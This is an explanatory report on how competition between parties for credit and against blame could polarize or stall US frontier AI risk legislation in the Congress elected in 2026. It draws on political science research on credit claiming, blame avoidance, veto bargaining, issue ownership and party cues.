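# Will Fights over Political Credit Polarize or Stall AI Risk Legislation?

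## What does it mean for AI risk legislation to polarize or stall, and where does it stand?

AI risk legislation is law that aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Such a law might require companies to test a system before releasing it, report dangerous incidents to the government, admit outside auditors, or get government approval before a release. In the United States, politicians from both parties have supported some law of this kind, but as of December 2026 Congress has not passed one.

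The delay may be due to how new and technical the subject is. Political scientists offer another explanation. Parties compete for credit when government does something popular and try to avoid blame when a policy goes badly, and either motive can lead politicians to block a law they would otherwise accept. This competition could polarize the issue, meaning that it would divide voters or legislators by party more than before. It could also stall the bills, meaning that they would never reach a deciding vote even though many people in both parties say they want a law.

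In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. President Donald Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029, so for those two years neither party can enact a federal law without some help from the other.

### What counts as AI risk legislation

Most of these bills target frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is typical. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer's duties would depend on its size.

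Other proposals go further. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, suggested in a November letter (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026) that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people in control of the process. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, expects a bill next year that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

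AI risk legislation regulates models based on what they can do, and much of it applies before anyone is hurt. One way to tell it apart from other AI rules is to ask what a rule would do about a dangerous model that no company has released yet. A deepfake law would do nothing at that stage, because it punishes people who publish fake images and requires websites to remove them. Rules on children's chatbots govern how companies treat young customers, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Data center rules cover land, electricity and water.

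Politicians often run these subjects together. Hickenlooper's letter names "AI safety" as one of three Democratic priorities, and it discusses lost entry-level jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, and the chance of a catastrophic incident. Hashim reports that voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centers in November, but a vote against a nearby data center is poor evidence of what someone thinks about testing frontier models. A national moratorium on data centers is a borderline case. It would count as AI risk legislation if its purpose were to slow the training of dangerous systems, but not if its purpose were to protect the local grid.

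### Four ways a bill can end

A bill passes with bipartisan support when most Democrats and most Republicans who vote on it support it. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, passed the House 409 to 2, and no senator objected to it.

A bill passes with one party when most members of that party vote for it and most members of the other vote against it, even if a few members of either party vote the other way. The Affordable Care Act became law this way in 2010, with no Republican votes on final passage.

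A bill stalls when many members on each side say they want a law but no deciding vote takes place. They may disagree about terms, their leaders may prefer to spend the time on something else, or one side may think that continuing the dispute would help it more in the next election than passing the law.

A bill fails through opposition when one party rejects it and has the votes to block it. In January 2022, Senate Republicans blocked a Democratic voting rights bill. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, then forced a vote on changing the Senate's rules so that the bill could pass. Forty-eight senators supported the change, but two Democrats joined the Republicans to defeat it (Mesa 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*).

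A stalled bill and an opposed bill can look alike, since neither becomes law and leaders seldom schedule votes they expect to lose. Public statements do not settle which it is, because safety is popular and even a senator who dislikes every bill on offer has reason to say they favor "guardrails". Better evidence is whether objectors propose their own text and whether they accept a compromise that gives them what they asked for.

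Polarization is a division among people, while stalling is something that happens to a bill, so either can occur without the other. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 even though health insurance was a polarized issue. A bill with sponsors from both parties can sit for years even when the issue hardly divides anyone. Each can also cause the other. A long stall gives the parties time to blame each other, and voters who had no view may adopt their own party's. If one party forces a law through, the other may turn against an idea it had little objection to before.

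### How a federal bill passes or fails

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber's leaders send it to a committee, which may ignore it. If the committee takes it up, it holds a markup, where members debate and amend the text and then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports, for instance, that the House Science Committee approved a bill on June 25, 2026, to write the existing federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law.

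A bill approved in committee may never get a vote by the whole House, because the majority's leaders control the schedule. AI bills have mostly stopped between committee and the floor. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry in the two chambers by mid-September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so no representative had to vote against them there.

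The quickest way to pass a bill in the Senate is by unanimous consent. A senator asks that the bill pass, and if nobody objects, it does, without a recorded vote. If even one senator objects, the majority leader can try to end debate with a cloture vote, which takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that the majority supports. This is the modern filibuster, and nobody has to keep talking to sustain it. Even after cloture succeeds, opponents can use up to 30 more hours of floor time. A leader with a full calendar may decide that a bill with 80 supporters and one determined opponent is not worth most of a week.

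Mesa describes two ways around the 60-vote threshold. Budget reconciliation bills need only 51 votes, but strict rules require them to deal with spending and taxes, so a duty to test AI models would not easily fit. The majority can also use the "nuclear option", setting a new precedent by simple majority vote that weakens or abolishes the filibuster.

Once both chambers have passed the same text, it goes to the president. He can sign it, veto it, or let it become law without his signature by doing neither for ten days, not counting Sundays. Congress can override a veto if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree.

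After a November election, the old Congress meets until January in a lame-duck session, where members who lost or are retiring still vote. Leaders often use these weeks to attach smaller bills to defense or spending bills that must pass. Bills that have not become law when the session ends expire. If a bill reaches the president in the last ten days, he can kill it by not signing it, and the Congress that passed it will no longer be there to override him.

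### The votes in January 2027

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska, the last Senate race to be decided, brought the Democratic caucus to 56 seats, including independents (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, November 17, 2026). In the House, Democrats had won at least 258 seats as of November 22 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026).

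| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | at least 258 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Change Senate rules by precedent | 51 | 56 | none |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | at least 258 | at most 32 |

These figures assume that every seat is filled, every member votes and no Democrat defects. Cloture takes three-fifths of the whole Senate, so a bill still needs 60 votes when supporters are absent. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, so it would need 64 votes instead of 67 if four senators were absent.

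Votes from only four of the 44 Republican senators would send a Democratic AI bill to the president, but overriding a veto would take 11, a quarter of them. An override would be harder in the Senate than in the House, where it would take fewer than one in five Republicans.

Abolishing the filibuster would not get around this. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) reports that Democrats can lose at most five votes on a rules change, and that four members of the caucus (Fetterman, Rosen, Warner and King) already oppose outright abolition. If Democrats succeeded, the obstacle would only move from the Senate to the White House. That might still change who gets the blame, because Republican senators can now stop an AI bill before it reaches Trump, whereas without the filibuster he would have to decide in public.

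A smaller reform could matter more for AI legislation. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, want to keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. Mesa notes that their package needs 67 votes. The two senators want a vote before Daines leaves in January.

Much depends on Trump, and observers disagree about him. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to force Democrats toward a light bill. Hashim thinks the defeat may lead Trump to change his advisers, and that softer opposition from AI companies could help persuade him to sign something "unthinkable a year ago". Hashim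 was writing the morning after the election and inferred this from Trump's incentives, not from any statement by the president. If he is right and only a handful of Republicans support the bill, a Republican president would sign a law passed almost entirely by Democrats, though Trump's approval would probably bring more Republicans with him.

Republicans control both chambers until January 3. In theory, that gives them a reason to make a deal in the lame-duck session, while they can still shape the text, and gives Democrats a reason to wait.

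### Preemption and the law as it stands

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which stops them. It can also make preemption temporary. A House draft of June 2026 would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

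Preemption matters because states have acted first. California, for example, passed a law on frontier developers in 2025. A federal law with light duties and broad preemption could therefore leave companies with fewer obligations than before, and a legislator who wants strict rules may vote against it for that reason alone. Companies and their allies may oppose a federal law without preemption because it would add to state rules without replacing any. Either kind of opposition can stall a bill even if nobody cares who gets the credit.

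As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers in general to test their models for catastrophic risks, report incidents or submit to audits. Congress has not written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, so a president could reshape or close it without congressional approval. Other federal law applies indirectly. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), the technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor pointed to export controls and product liability, and said it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for a federal pause on AI development.

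The pending bills include the FRONTIER Act, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the House Science Committee's bill on the standards center. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Any of these bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

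## Why would politicians block a law that their own voters want?

A party can like what a bill would do and still expect to lose if it passes, because voters may credit the other party. In the 1970s, political scientists began asking why members of Congress seek credit and fear blame, and they later showed how those motives can lead members to refuse a deal they would otherwise take.

### Credit claiming and blame avoidance

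In *Congress* (first published in 1974), Mayhew (2004) argues that members of Congress act mainly to get reelected, and sorts what they do for that purpose into three activities. They advertise to make their names familiar. They take positions, saying things their voters like to hear. And they engage in credit claiming, which means trying to convince voters that they personally caused something good the government did.

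A senator who takes a position by giving a speech in favor of AI safety keeps most of the benefit even if the bill fails a month later. To get credit for a law, a member usually needs the law to pass and a believable story about what they did to bring it about. That story is easier to tell about a bridge in the member's district than about a national law that 300 colleagues also voted for. Parties can claim credit for national laws more easily than individual members can, because many voters know which party ran Congress and which president signed the bill.

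AI risk legislation is hard to claim credit for. If it works, it prevents a disaster, which leaves its sponsors with no visible result to show voters. They can still take credit for acting while people were worried, but that credit is weaker than what a tax cut brings.

Voters may also hear fewer claims of credit than politicians assume. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, reports that members who claim credit more often are more effective legislators, and that survey respondents believe such claims and respond well to them. But the claims appear to reach few people, so a rival's credit should usually do a party little harm, and a party that blocks a law to prevent it may be overreacting. A president's signing ceremony is more likely to cause trouble, because it reaches people who never see a representative's newsletter.

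Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributes this to voters' negativity bias, meaning that people react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. A politician who understands this will give up credit to avoid a smaller amount of blame. Blame avoidance in this sense means acting to escape responsibility for a bad outcome, even if that means giving up a good policy.

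Weaver's strategies for avoiding blame include agenda limitation, scapegoating, "passing the buck" and "jumping on the bandwagon". In AI policy, a committee chair who fears a hard vote can limit the agenda by never scheduling a markup. After an incident, members can scapegoat the company or the previous administration. Congress can pass the buck by telling an agency to decide which models are too dangerous, so that the agency takes the complaints. Members who disliked a bill can jump on the bandwagon once it looks certain to pass, so a lopsided final vote does not prove that everyone agreed all along.

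Fear of blame can also lead politicians to support a law. A senator might worry about being blamed for stopping a testing requirement six months before an AI system helped someone attack a hospital, but also about having voted for a law that companies later blame for layoffs or for China's progress. Weaver's theory implies that the senator will guard against whichever accusation seems more likely to stick, but the theory alone doesn't predict which one that is.

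Weaver was more pessimistic about the overall effect in a later paper. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver 2013) observes that negative messages about opponents have spread from election campaigns into policymaking, and that this kind of politics tends to end in stalemate.

### Refusing a compromise on purpose

Blame avoidance explains why politicians evade a decision, but not why they would reject an offer that improves on current law by their own standards. The best-known account of such rejections is John Gilmour's 1995 book on what he called strategic disagreement, in which politicians refuse an acceptable compromise because the dispute would help them more in the next election than passing the law.

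According to Gilmour's *Strategic Disagreement*, politicians worry that compromise may look like a betrayal of faithful supporters, lose them their advantage on an issue before an election, or make it harder to get the rest of what they want later. The last worry concerns policy more than credit. A Democrat who wants mandatory testing of frontier models might reject a bill that only requires incident reports, fearing, perhaps wrongly, that Congress would then consider the subject closed for a decade.

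*The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) models the electoral worry formally. A Congress controlled by the other party writes a bill, which the president signs or vetoes. Congress and the president fully know each other's views, but voters don't know the president's, so they learn about them from the bill and whether he signs it. The president wants to look moderate, while Congress wants him to look extreme.

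An example with invented numbers shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose AI policy is measured on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict rules), and voters want 6. A moderate president would want 5 and an extreme one would want 2. Voters think there is a 30 percent chance that this president is extreme, so they expect him to be 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 points away from them. Congress knows that he is extreme. It sends him a bill that a moderate would sign, and he vetoes it. Voters now know that he is extreme, and the distance they see between him and themselves rises from 1.9 to 4 points.

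Congress has gained 2.1 points of contrast but given up whatever a milder bill would have achieved. If its members care enough about the contrast, they will provoke the veto even though both sides preferred some milder bill to no law. If voters had already put the chance at 90 percent, the expected distance would have been 3.7, and the veto would have added only 0.3.

Cameron and McCarty's *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (2004) lists several implications of the model. Voters must be uncertain about the president, because otherwise they would learn nothing from a veto. Provoked vetoes are more likely when voters think the president agrees with them. They happen on issues that the president cares about more than Congress does, since a Congress that cared mainly about the policy would accept the compromise. They should also be more common in election years, if politicians then care more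 about votes and less about policy.

Groseclose and McCarty used data from 1956 to 1992 to test one prediction of the model, that a veto should hurt the president. They found that his approval fell by about two percentage points after he vetoed a major bill. This supports the model but doesn't show that Congress provoked the vetoes on purpose.

Gilmour tried to show that more directly in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*. Charles Cameron's rival explanation is that vetoes result from mistakes. Congress does not know exactly what the president will accept, asks for too much, and tries again. That explanation fails for any bill that everyone already knew would be vetoed, so Gilmour checked what newspapers reported when each bill passed. He covered six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all under divided government, and left out minor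 bills. Observers had called 30 vetoes certain, the president had threatened 17 more, and only 13 were in doubt. Gilmour judged 28 of the 78 bills to be deliberate attempts to embarrass the president. In 2000, for example, a Republican Congress passed a cut in Social Security taxes on the eve of the party's convention, expecting President Clinton to veto it.

Gilmour classified the bills himself, and deciding which ones Congress meant to provoke a veto takes judgment. Cameron, using a stricter standard, found only five clear cases from 1945 to 1992. But Gilmour also checked 86 fairly important bills that became law. None had looked certain to be vetoed when it passed, and only one had faced a veto threat. Presidents seldom bluff at that stage, so a Congress that passes a bill despite a veto threat, without the votes to override, can expect a veto.

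Democrats could try the same tactic starting in January 2027, but the filibuster may keep them from sending President Trump an AI bill to veto. They would then have to rely on a failed cloture vote, with Senate Republicans blocking the bill instead of the president.

Provoking a refusal can also backfire. Williamson and Sievert (2024), in *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, ran a survey experiment on how people react to a veto. Some thought worse of the president. But people who were told that Congress had provoked the veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure, as were people who knew more about politics. This held after controlling for party and approval. A party trying this tactic would be relying on voters not to notice the provocation, and many might not notice it.

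### Close elections and presidential endorsements

Politicians have long had these motives, but Congress has not always behaved this way. Frances Lee, a political scientist now at Princeton, thinks it changed because control of government is now contested more often. After 1932, Democrats seemed to have a permanent hold on Congress. Republicans unexpectedly won the Senate in 1980, and almost every election since has put control of at least one institution in doubt. In *Frances E. Lee's "Insecure Majorities"*, a piece about her own book, Lee (2016) argues that this competition made parties more confrontational, because each now had a reason to make the other look unfit to govern.

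Her example is the House Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills. Republicans on the committee had long worked with Democrats and got some of what they wanted. In the 1980s junior Republicans began to object that if the two parties wrote and passed spending bills together, voters would have little reason to replace the Democrats. They forced floor votes on across-the-board cuts to show how the parties differed, while senior Republicans on the committee begged them to stop. Senate Democrats, newly in the minority, likewise staged votes on subjects such as Social Security cuts.

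In an interview with Andy Fitch, *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, Lee said that a minority party bargains when it expects to stay in the minority, since a few lines in someone else's bill are the best it can get. If it hopes to win in two years, it may prefer to wait and write the bill itself.

The effect of close elections is hard to isolate because the parties were also drifting apart ideologically after 1980. A conservative party and a liberal party would fight more than two ideologically mixed ones even if control of Congress were never in doubt. Lee's work on presidents deals with this problem better because it covers issues on which the parties have little ideological disagreement.

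Lee first set out the finding in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), which covers the Senate from 1981 to 2004. She argues that a president is the most visible leader of his party, so his successes help his own party's members and do little for the other party's. The opposition therefore has a reason to resist whatever he champions. Presidents might simply choose issues that already split the parties, so Lee controlled for the content of the issues and still found the parties farther apart on the president's items.

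Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reports that in this research, 39 percent of Senate cases on issues where the two sides had no clear ideological positions ended in party-line votes. The share rose to 56 percent when the president took a position. Lee developed the argument in her 2009 book *Beyond Ideology*, which has a chapter on partisan fights over good government, a goal that nobody openly opposes.

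This seems like it could matter for AI risk legislation, since no one campaigns in favor of AI disasters. A presidential endorsement would bring in some votes from the president's party and might drive away some from the other. But even with the increase of 17 percentage points, 44 percent of these cases have no party-line vote, so an endorsement is far from fatal to a bill. The research covers votes in the Senate, not whether ordinary voters follow a president's signal on a new subject, which is a question for the study of party cues.

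### A worked example

The following example puts these motives together. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Party A sponsors an AI risk bill, and party B has the votes to block it. B likes the policy and values it at 4. If the bill passes, voters will give A credit, which will hurt B by 6 in the next election. B will also get some credit, worth 2. So supporting the bill is worth 4 − 6 + 2 = 0 to B.

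If B blocks the bill, it loses nothing unless an AI incident happens before the election. Suppose the chance of an incident is 0.2, the political damage would be 10, and B would take half the blame. B's expected loss from blocking is then 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1. Supporting the bill has a payoff of 0, so B supports it.

Now suppose that A keeps all the credit, perhaps by refusing to let B's members sponsor the bill. Supporting the bill is then worth 4 − 6 = −2 to B. Blocking it is still worth −1, so B blocks a law whose content it likes. If the chance of an incident rises to 0.5, blocking is worth −2.5, and B supports the bill again.

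| Case | Value of supporting | Value of blocking | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B shares the credit, incident chance 0.2 | 0 | −1 | Support |
| B gets no credit, incident chance 0.2 | −2 | −1 | Block |
| B gets no credit, incident chance 0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | Support |
| B gets no credit, incident chance 0.5, B takes 30% of the blame | −2 | −1.5 | Block |

In general, B supports the bill when V − C + S > −(p × D × b). V is the value of the policy to B, C is the harm to B from A getting credit, and S is B's share of the credit. The chance of an incident is p, the political damage is D, and B's share of the blame is b. If B gets no credit, it supports the bill only when the chance of an incident is above 0.4. If it gets its share, it supports the bill at any chance above zero.

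The last row of the table shows Weaver's scapegoating. If B can persuade voters that the company or the president was mostly at fault, it can be better off blocking the bill even when an incident is quite likely. Lee's argument concerns the 6 that B loses when its rival gets credit. That loss is smaller when control of Congress is not at stake, and if it were 3, B would support the bill without any credit of its own.

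Party A also has a choice. It can offer B the 2 points of credit and get its law, or keep them and get a campaign issue. Outsiders who see B vote no will tend to blame B, though A may have written the bill so that B would reject it.

The example leaves out a good deal. It assumes that passing the law protects B from blame, but voters might punish both parties if an incident happened anyway. B's choice also depends on the chance of an incident that voters would connect to the missing law, and politicians can only guess at that chance. Finally, B is a party whose members can disagree. In the Senate of 2027, four Republicans who weigh their own political gains and losses differently could help end debate without the rest of their party.

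### Why most major laws still pass with votes from both parties

Recent laws have mostly passed with votes from both parties. If rivalry over credit usually decided the fate of bills, most would have been party-line laws. James Curry and Lee made this case in their 2020 book *The Limits of Party*. In *Congress as Problem Solver* (2026), which carries the data through 2024, they report that over the past 50 years the average bill that became law won 77 votes in the Senate and 78 percent of the House. For important laws the figures are 77 votes and 70 percent. These averages have changed little even though the parties have polarized a great deal.

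Curry and Lee also looked at the bills that ought to be the most partisan, the majority party's own priorities. From leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers that leaders reserve for themselves, they listed 312 priorities since 1985. Congress enacted a law on 152 of them. In 54 percent of those cases the majority started with a partisan proposal and then backed down to win votes from the minority. In 33 percent it sought broad support from the start, and in 8 percent it traded some of its own priorities for some of the minority's. It passed the law over the minority's opposition, without significant concessions, in only 14 percent. (The shares add up to more than 100 because some laws took more than one route.)

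Only that last route gives the majority exclusive credit. In every other case the minority can claim some of the credit, and it usually does. At least one of the minority's top leaders endorsed 83 percent of these laws. In terms of the worked example, B normally gets its 2 points, because A needs B's votes and must offer something in return.

This is strong evidence that passing a law normally requires sharing credit, but weaker evidence about bills that die. Curry and Lee's percentages cover only the 152 priorities that led to new laws. The other 160, slightly more than half, did not. Some failed because the parties disagreed about policy, and others because the majority party was divided. Fights over credit may have killed some too, but data on enacted laws cannot show how many.

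Congress has also become more partisan since their data end. In Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026), a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3 percent of roll calls in 2025, the highest share in the history of the study. The previous record was 74.6 percent in 2023. Republicans also passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in 2025, which Curry and Lee describe as the most ambitious single-party law to date.

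Both findings can be true, because most roll calls are not on bills that become law with broad support. NOTUS's *Fewer Debates and Laws, More Nominees* reports that budget reconciliation, spending bills and nominations account for a very large share of the Senate's recorded votes. Uncontroversial bills often pass without a recorded vote. But Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat with long experience of bipartisan negotiation, told NOTUS that good-faith talks have broken down as party-line bills have multiplied. If she is right, the older averages may be too optimistic for an AI bill in 2027.

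### How to tell a fight over credit from a fight over substance

Politicians who oppose a bill because someone else would get the credit do not say so. They criticize its flaws instead, and most bills have some. The theories suggest four signs that credit is the real obstacle, though each can have an innocent explanation.

A party may reject terms that it once accepted or demanded, as many Republican senators did with the border bill of 2024. In AI policy, a politician might reverse position on unchanged terms because the technology has changed. A senator who thought voluntary testing was enough in 2024 might reasonably think otherwise two years later. A senator who has honestly changed their mind should give a reason based on new facts and keep the new position no matter who sponsors the next bill.

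Positions may also change with the sponsor or the president. Lee's example is the federal borrowing limit, which parties oppose raising when they are out of power and raise when they are in it. This is the strongest of the signs, because it is hard to attribute a member's reversal to the merits when only the president has changed. But it can be observed only after a change of power, and AI risk is a new subject in Congress.

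When each party has its own nearly identical version of a law and neither will cosponsor the other's, the sponsors are probably competing for credit. But similar bills can still differ in the clause that matters most. Two AI bills might have the same rules on testing and incident reports and differ only on preemption, which many legislators think is worth a fight. Members of the same party also file duplicate bills, often because they sit on different committees.

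Finally, refusals may cluster before elections. According to Cameron and McCarty's review, refusals should rise in election years if politicians refuse deals to create campaign issues. If they refuse in order to get better terms, vetoes of important bills should fall toward the end of a session, when there is little time left to benefit from a reputation for toughness. The evidence on vetoes is mixed. In a study of individual bills, Gilmour found vetoes less likely in midterm election years, and suggested that a president who expects their party to lose seats cannot hope for a better offer from the next Congress.

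A lame-duck session makes it easier to tell whether a party blocked a bill because of the campaign, since the same members are still in office and the campaign is over. If a party accepts in December a text it refused in October, the campaign is the most likely reason for the refusal, unless the election also changed who will write the next bill.

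## How does an issue come to belong to one party?

The credit a party gets for a law depends partly on how voters already saw the party. If voters already trust Democrats more on a subject, Republicans can vote for a good law on it and gain very little. Political scientists call this settled trust "issue ownership." They have also studied how voters who had no view of a subject become divided over it by party. Either or both could happen with AI safety.

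### Valence issues and the parties that own them

In the 1950s the economist Anthony Downs pictured elections as competition along a line from left to right, with each voter choosing the nearest party. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, argued that this picture fits real voters badly, partly because some issues don't have two sides. On a position issue such as abortion, voters want different things from the law. Corruption is a valence issue, meaning that nearly everyone wants less of it and the parties compete over who can deliver that.

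Preventing an AI disaster is also a valence issue, but voters can disagree about how to do it. One voter may want to require government approval for each new model, and another may think that this would only help China catch up. Most valence issues involve a similar dispute about means, so they can become more divisive without anyone changing their mind about the goal.

When the parties share a goal, voters have to choose between them on reputation. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, builds on this to argue that a campaign works mainly by changing which problems voters have in mind, so candidates stress the problems their party is known for handling better. He analyzed news reports, the problems voters named as important, and votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. The candidates did stress different problems, and voters' concerns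 helped predict their votes even after he accounted for the usual predictors. Later research is mixed, and some of it finds that candidates converge on whatever the electorate cares about.

Pollsters measure issue ownership by asking which party would do a better job on an issue. According to Warner's *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*, Americans trust Democrats more on the environment, health care, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defense and low taxes. But in survey results published on the London School of Economics blog (LSE 2022), Democrats and Republicans each rated their own party better on all six issues tested, while independents mostly followed this pattern of trust. A reputation for handling AI safety well would therefore probably matter most among people without a firm party.

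### What ownership rests on

Voters might trust a party on an issue because they like its policies, because it gets results, or because it cares more about the issue than its rival. In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan (2013) tested these explanations against forty years of polls, laws and budgets.

Parties' priorities explained which issues they owned. Each party's activists and ordinary supporters ranked the issues it owned above others, and in government the party passed major laws and spent money on them. Popular policies were a poor explanation. For decades the typical voter was more likely to agree with Republicans on jobs policy and with Democrats on foreign policy, though the other party had the better reputation on each issue. Results were also a poor explanation, since national conditions did not detectably improve on an issue when the party that owned it held power, and most people pay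 too little attention to measures of those conditions to notice changes.

If Egan is right, a party could own AI safety without having the most popular or most effective bill, but it would need to keep legislating and spending on the subject for years. He limits the idea to issues where Americans agree on the goal and want the federal government to pursue it. No party can own abortion in this sense, because a stance that improves its reputation with some voters harms it with others.

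Researchers disagree about how long ownership lasts. Egan found that the parties mostly owned the same issues in the 2000s as in the 1970s. *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*, a chapter by Jane Green and Will Jennings, draws on 10,920 survey questions from five countries and finds more change. The Democrats' best-rated issue changed from welfare and housing to the environment in about 2000. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement, because Green and Jennings ranked each party's issues against one another, whereas the usual method compares the two parties on the same issue. A party's rating on its best issue can fall while it still leads its rival on that issue.

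### How an issue sorts the parties

A party can own an issue without the issue dividing voters. Republicans have long had the better reputation on crime, but Democrats want safe streets too. *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson's book about race, explains how an issue comes to divide the parties. In the 1950s each party had supporters and opponents of civil rights laws. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, a senator who had voted against it. In Carmines and Stimson's account, politicians moved first, then activists, then ordinary voters over many years, partly because new voters replaced older ones.

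An issue starts to belong to one party when party leaders take visible sides. Until then, voters have no party position to follow. The news media report the leaders' positions, and people who pay close attention to politics adopt their party's, while others take longer or never notice. Activists and donors who care about the issue then gather in the party that agrees with them, and those who disagree with their party leave it or go quiet. Later candidates need these activists' and donors' money and primary votes, so they take the same position whether or not they care about the issue.

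The order can vary, and in Egan's history of tax policy, activists were involved from the start. Republicans had traditionally cared more about balanced budgets than low taxes. Howard Jarvis, a California activist, had worked with state Republicans on tax limits since the late 1960s, and in 1978 the state's voters approved his strict cap on property taxes. On the same day, Jeffrey Bell, another activist, beat a liberal Republican senator in the New Jersey primary. Republicans in Congress had introduced a bill in 1977 to cut income tax rates by about 30 percent. It had little chance then, but in 1981 it became the centerpiece of President Ronald Reagan's tax law.

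Later Republicans kept the position. President George H. W. Bush accepted tax increases in a bipartisan deal in 1990, and when he lost in 1992, conservatives blamed the deal. By 2012, no Republican in Congress had voted for a broad-based tax increase since, according to a conservative writer whom Egan cites. So primaries and donations could give a party a position on AI even if its leaders stay vague.

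### Do voters follow their leaders?

Experiments have mostly tested one link in this process, how a leader's position affects the opinions of the party's voters. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands, which voters use to form their own view. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which students read about a generous or a strict welfare program and were told which party backed it. Liberals favored the strict program when told that Democrats supported it, and conservatives favored the generous one when told that Republicans did. Most believed they had judged the policy on its content.

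James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) gave people strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration, and varied whether the parties appeared to be far apart. When the parties seemed close, people tended to favor the side with the stronger argument. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in their opinions. If this holds for AI, the case for testing frontier models would persuade fewer people after the parties had split over it.

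Cohen's results could reflect reasonable trust, since a Democrat may assume that a bill her party supports fits her values. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope addressed this possibility in a 2019 experiment by using Donald Trump, who has said so many different things that people would believe he held either a liberal or a conservative position. His supporters moved toward whichever position they were told he held.

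*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023) repeated the test with 978 people and 20 issues around the 2018 midterm elections. Before the election, respondents rated how much they cared about each issue. Afterward, they said whether they supported a policy on it. For each question, the researchers randomly told them that Trump had taken the liberal position, that he had taken the conservative one, or nothing about him. Answers counted as 1 for the liberal position, −1 for the conservative position and 0 for "don't know". The table gives the change in Republicans' answers compared with those of Republicans who were told nothing about Trump. The first row comes from the paper's supplement.

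| Republican respondents | Told that Trump took the liberal position | Told that Trump took the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.24 | −0.15 |
| Care "not at all" about the issue | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| Care "very much" | +0.22 | −0.18 |

A change of 0.24 is equivalent to 12 of every 100 Republicans switching from the conservative answer to the liberal one. That is a substantial effect for one sentence, though most people kept their opinion. Democrats hardly moved in either direction.

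Republicans who cared a lot about an issue were harder to move toward the liberal side and easier to move toward the conservative side. The experiment gives firmer evidence that Republicans followed Trump than that caring about an issue held them back, because the margins of error around the estimates of 0.32 and 0.22 overlap a good deal. The pattern depended on how much each person cared, and it disappeared when the researchers used an issue's average importance to the public instead.

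Experiments like these measure opinions minutes after a single message, but people outside a survey hear many conflicting messages. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) uses surveys that interviewed the same people several times during real campaigns. Lenz found that voters often chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's policy views, so leaders also influence opinion outside experiments.

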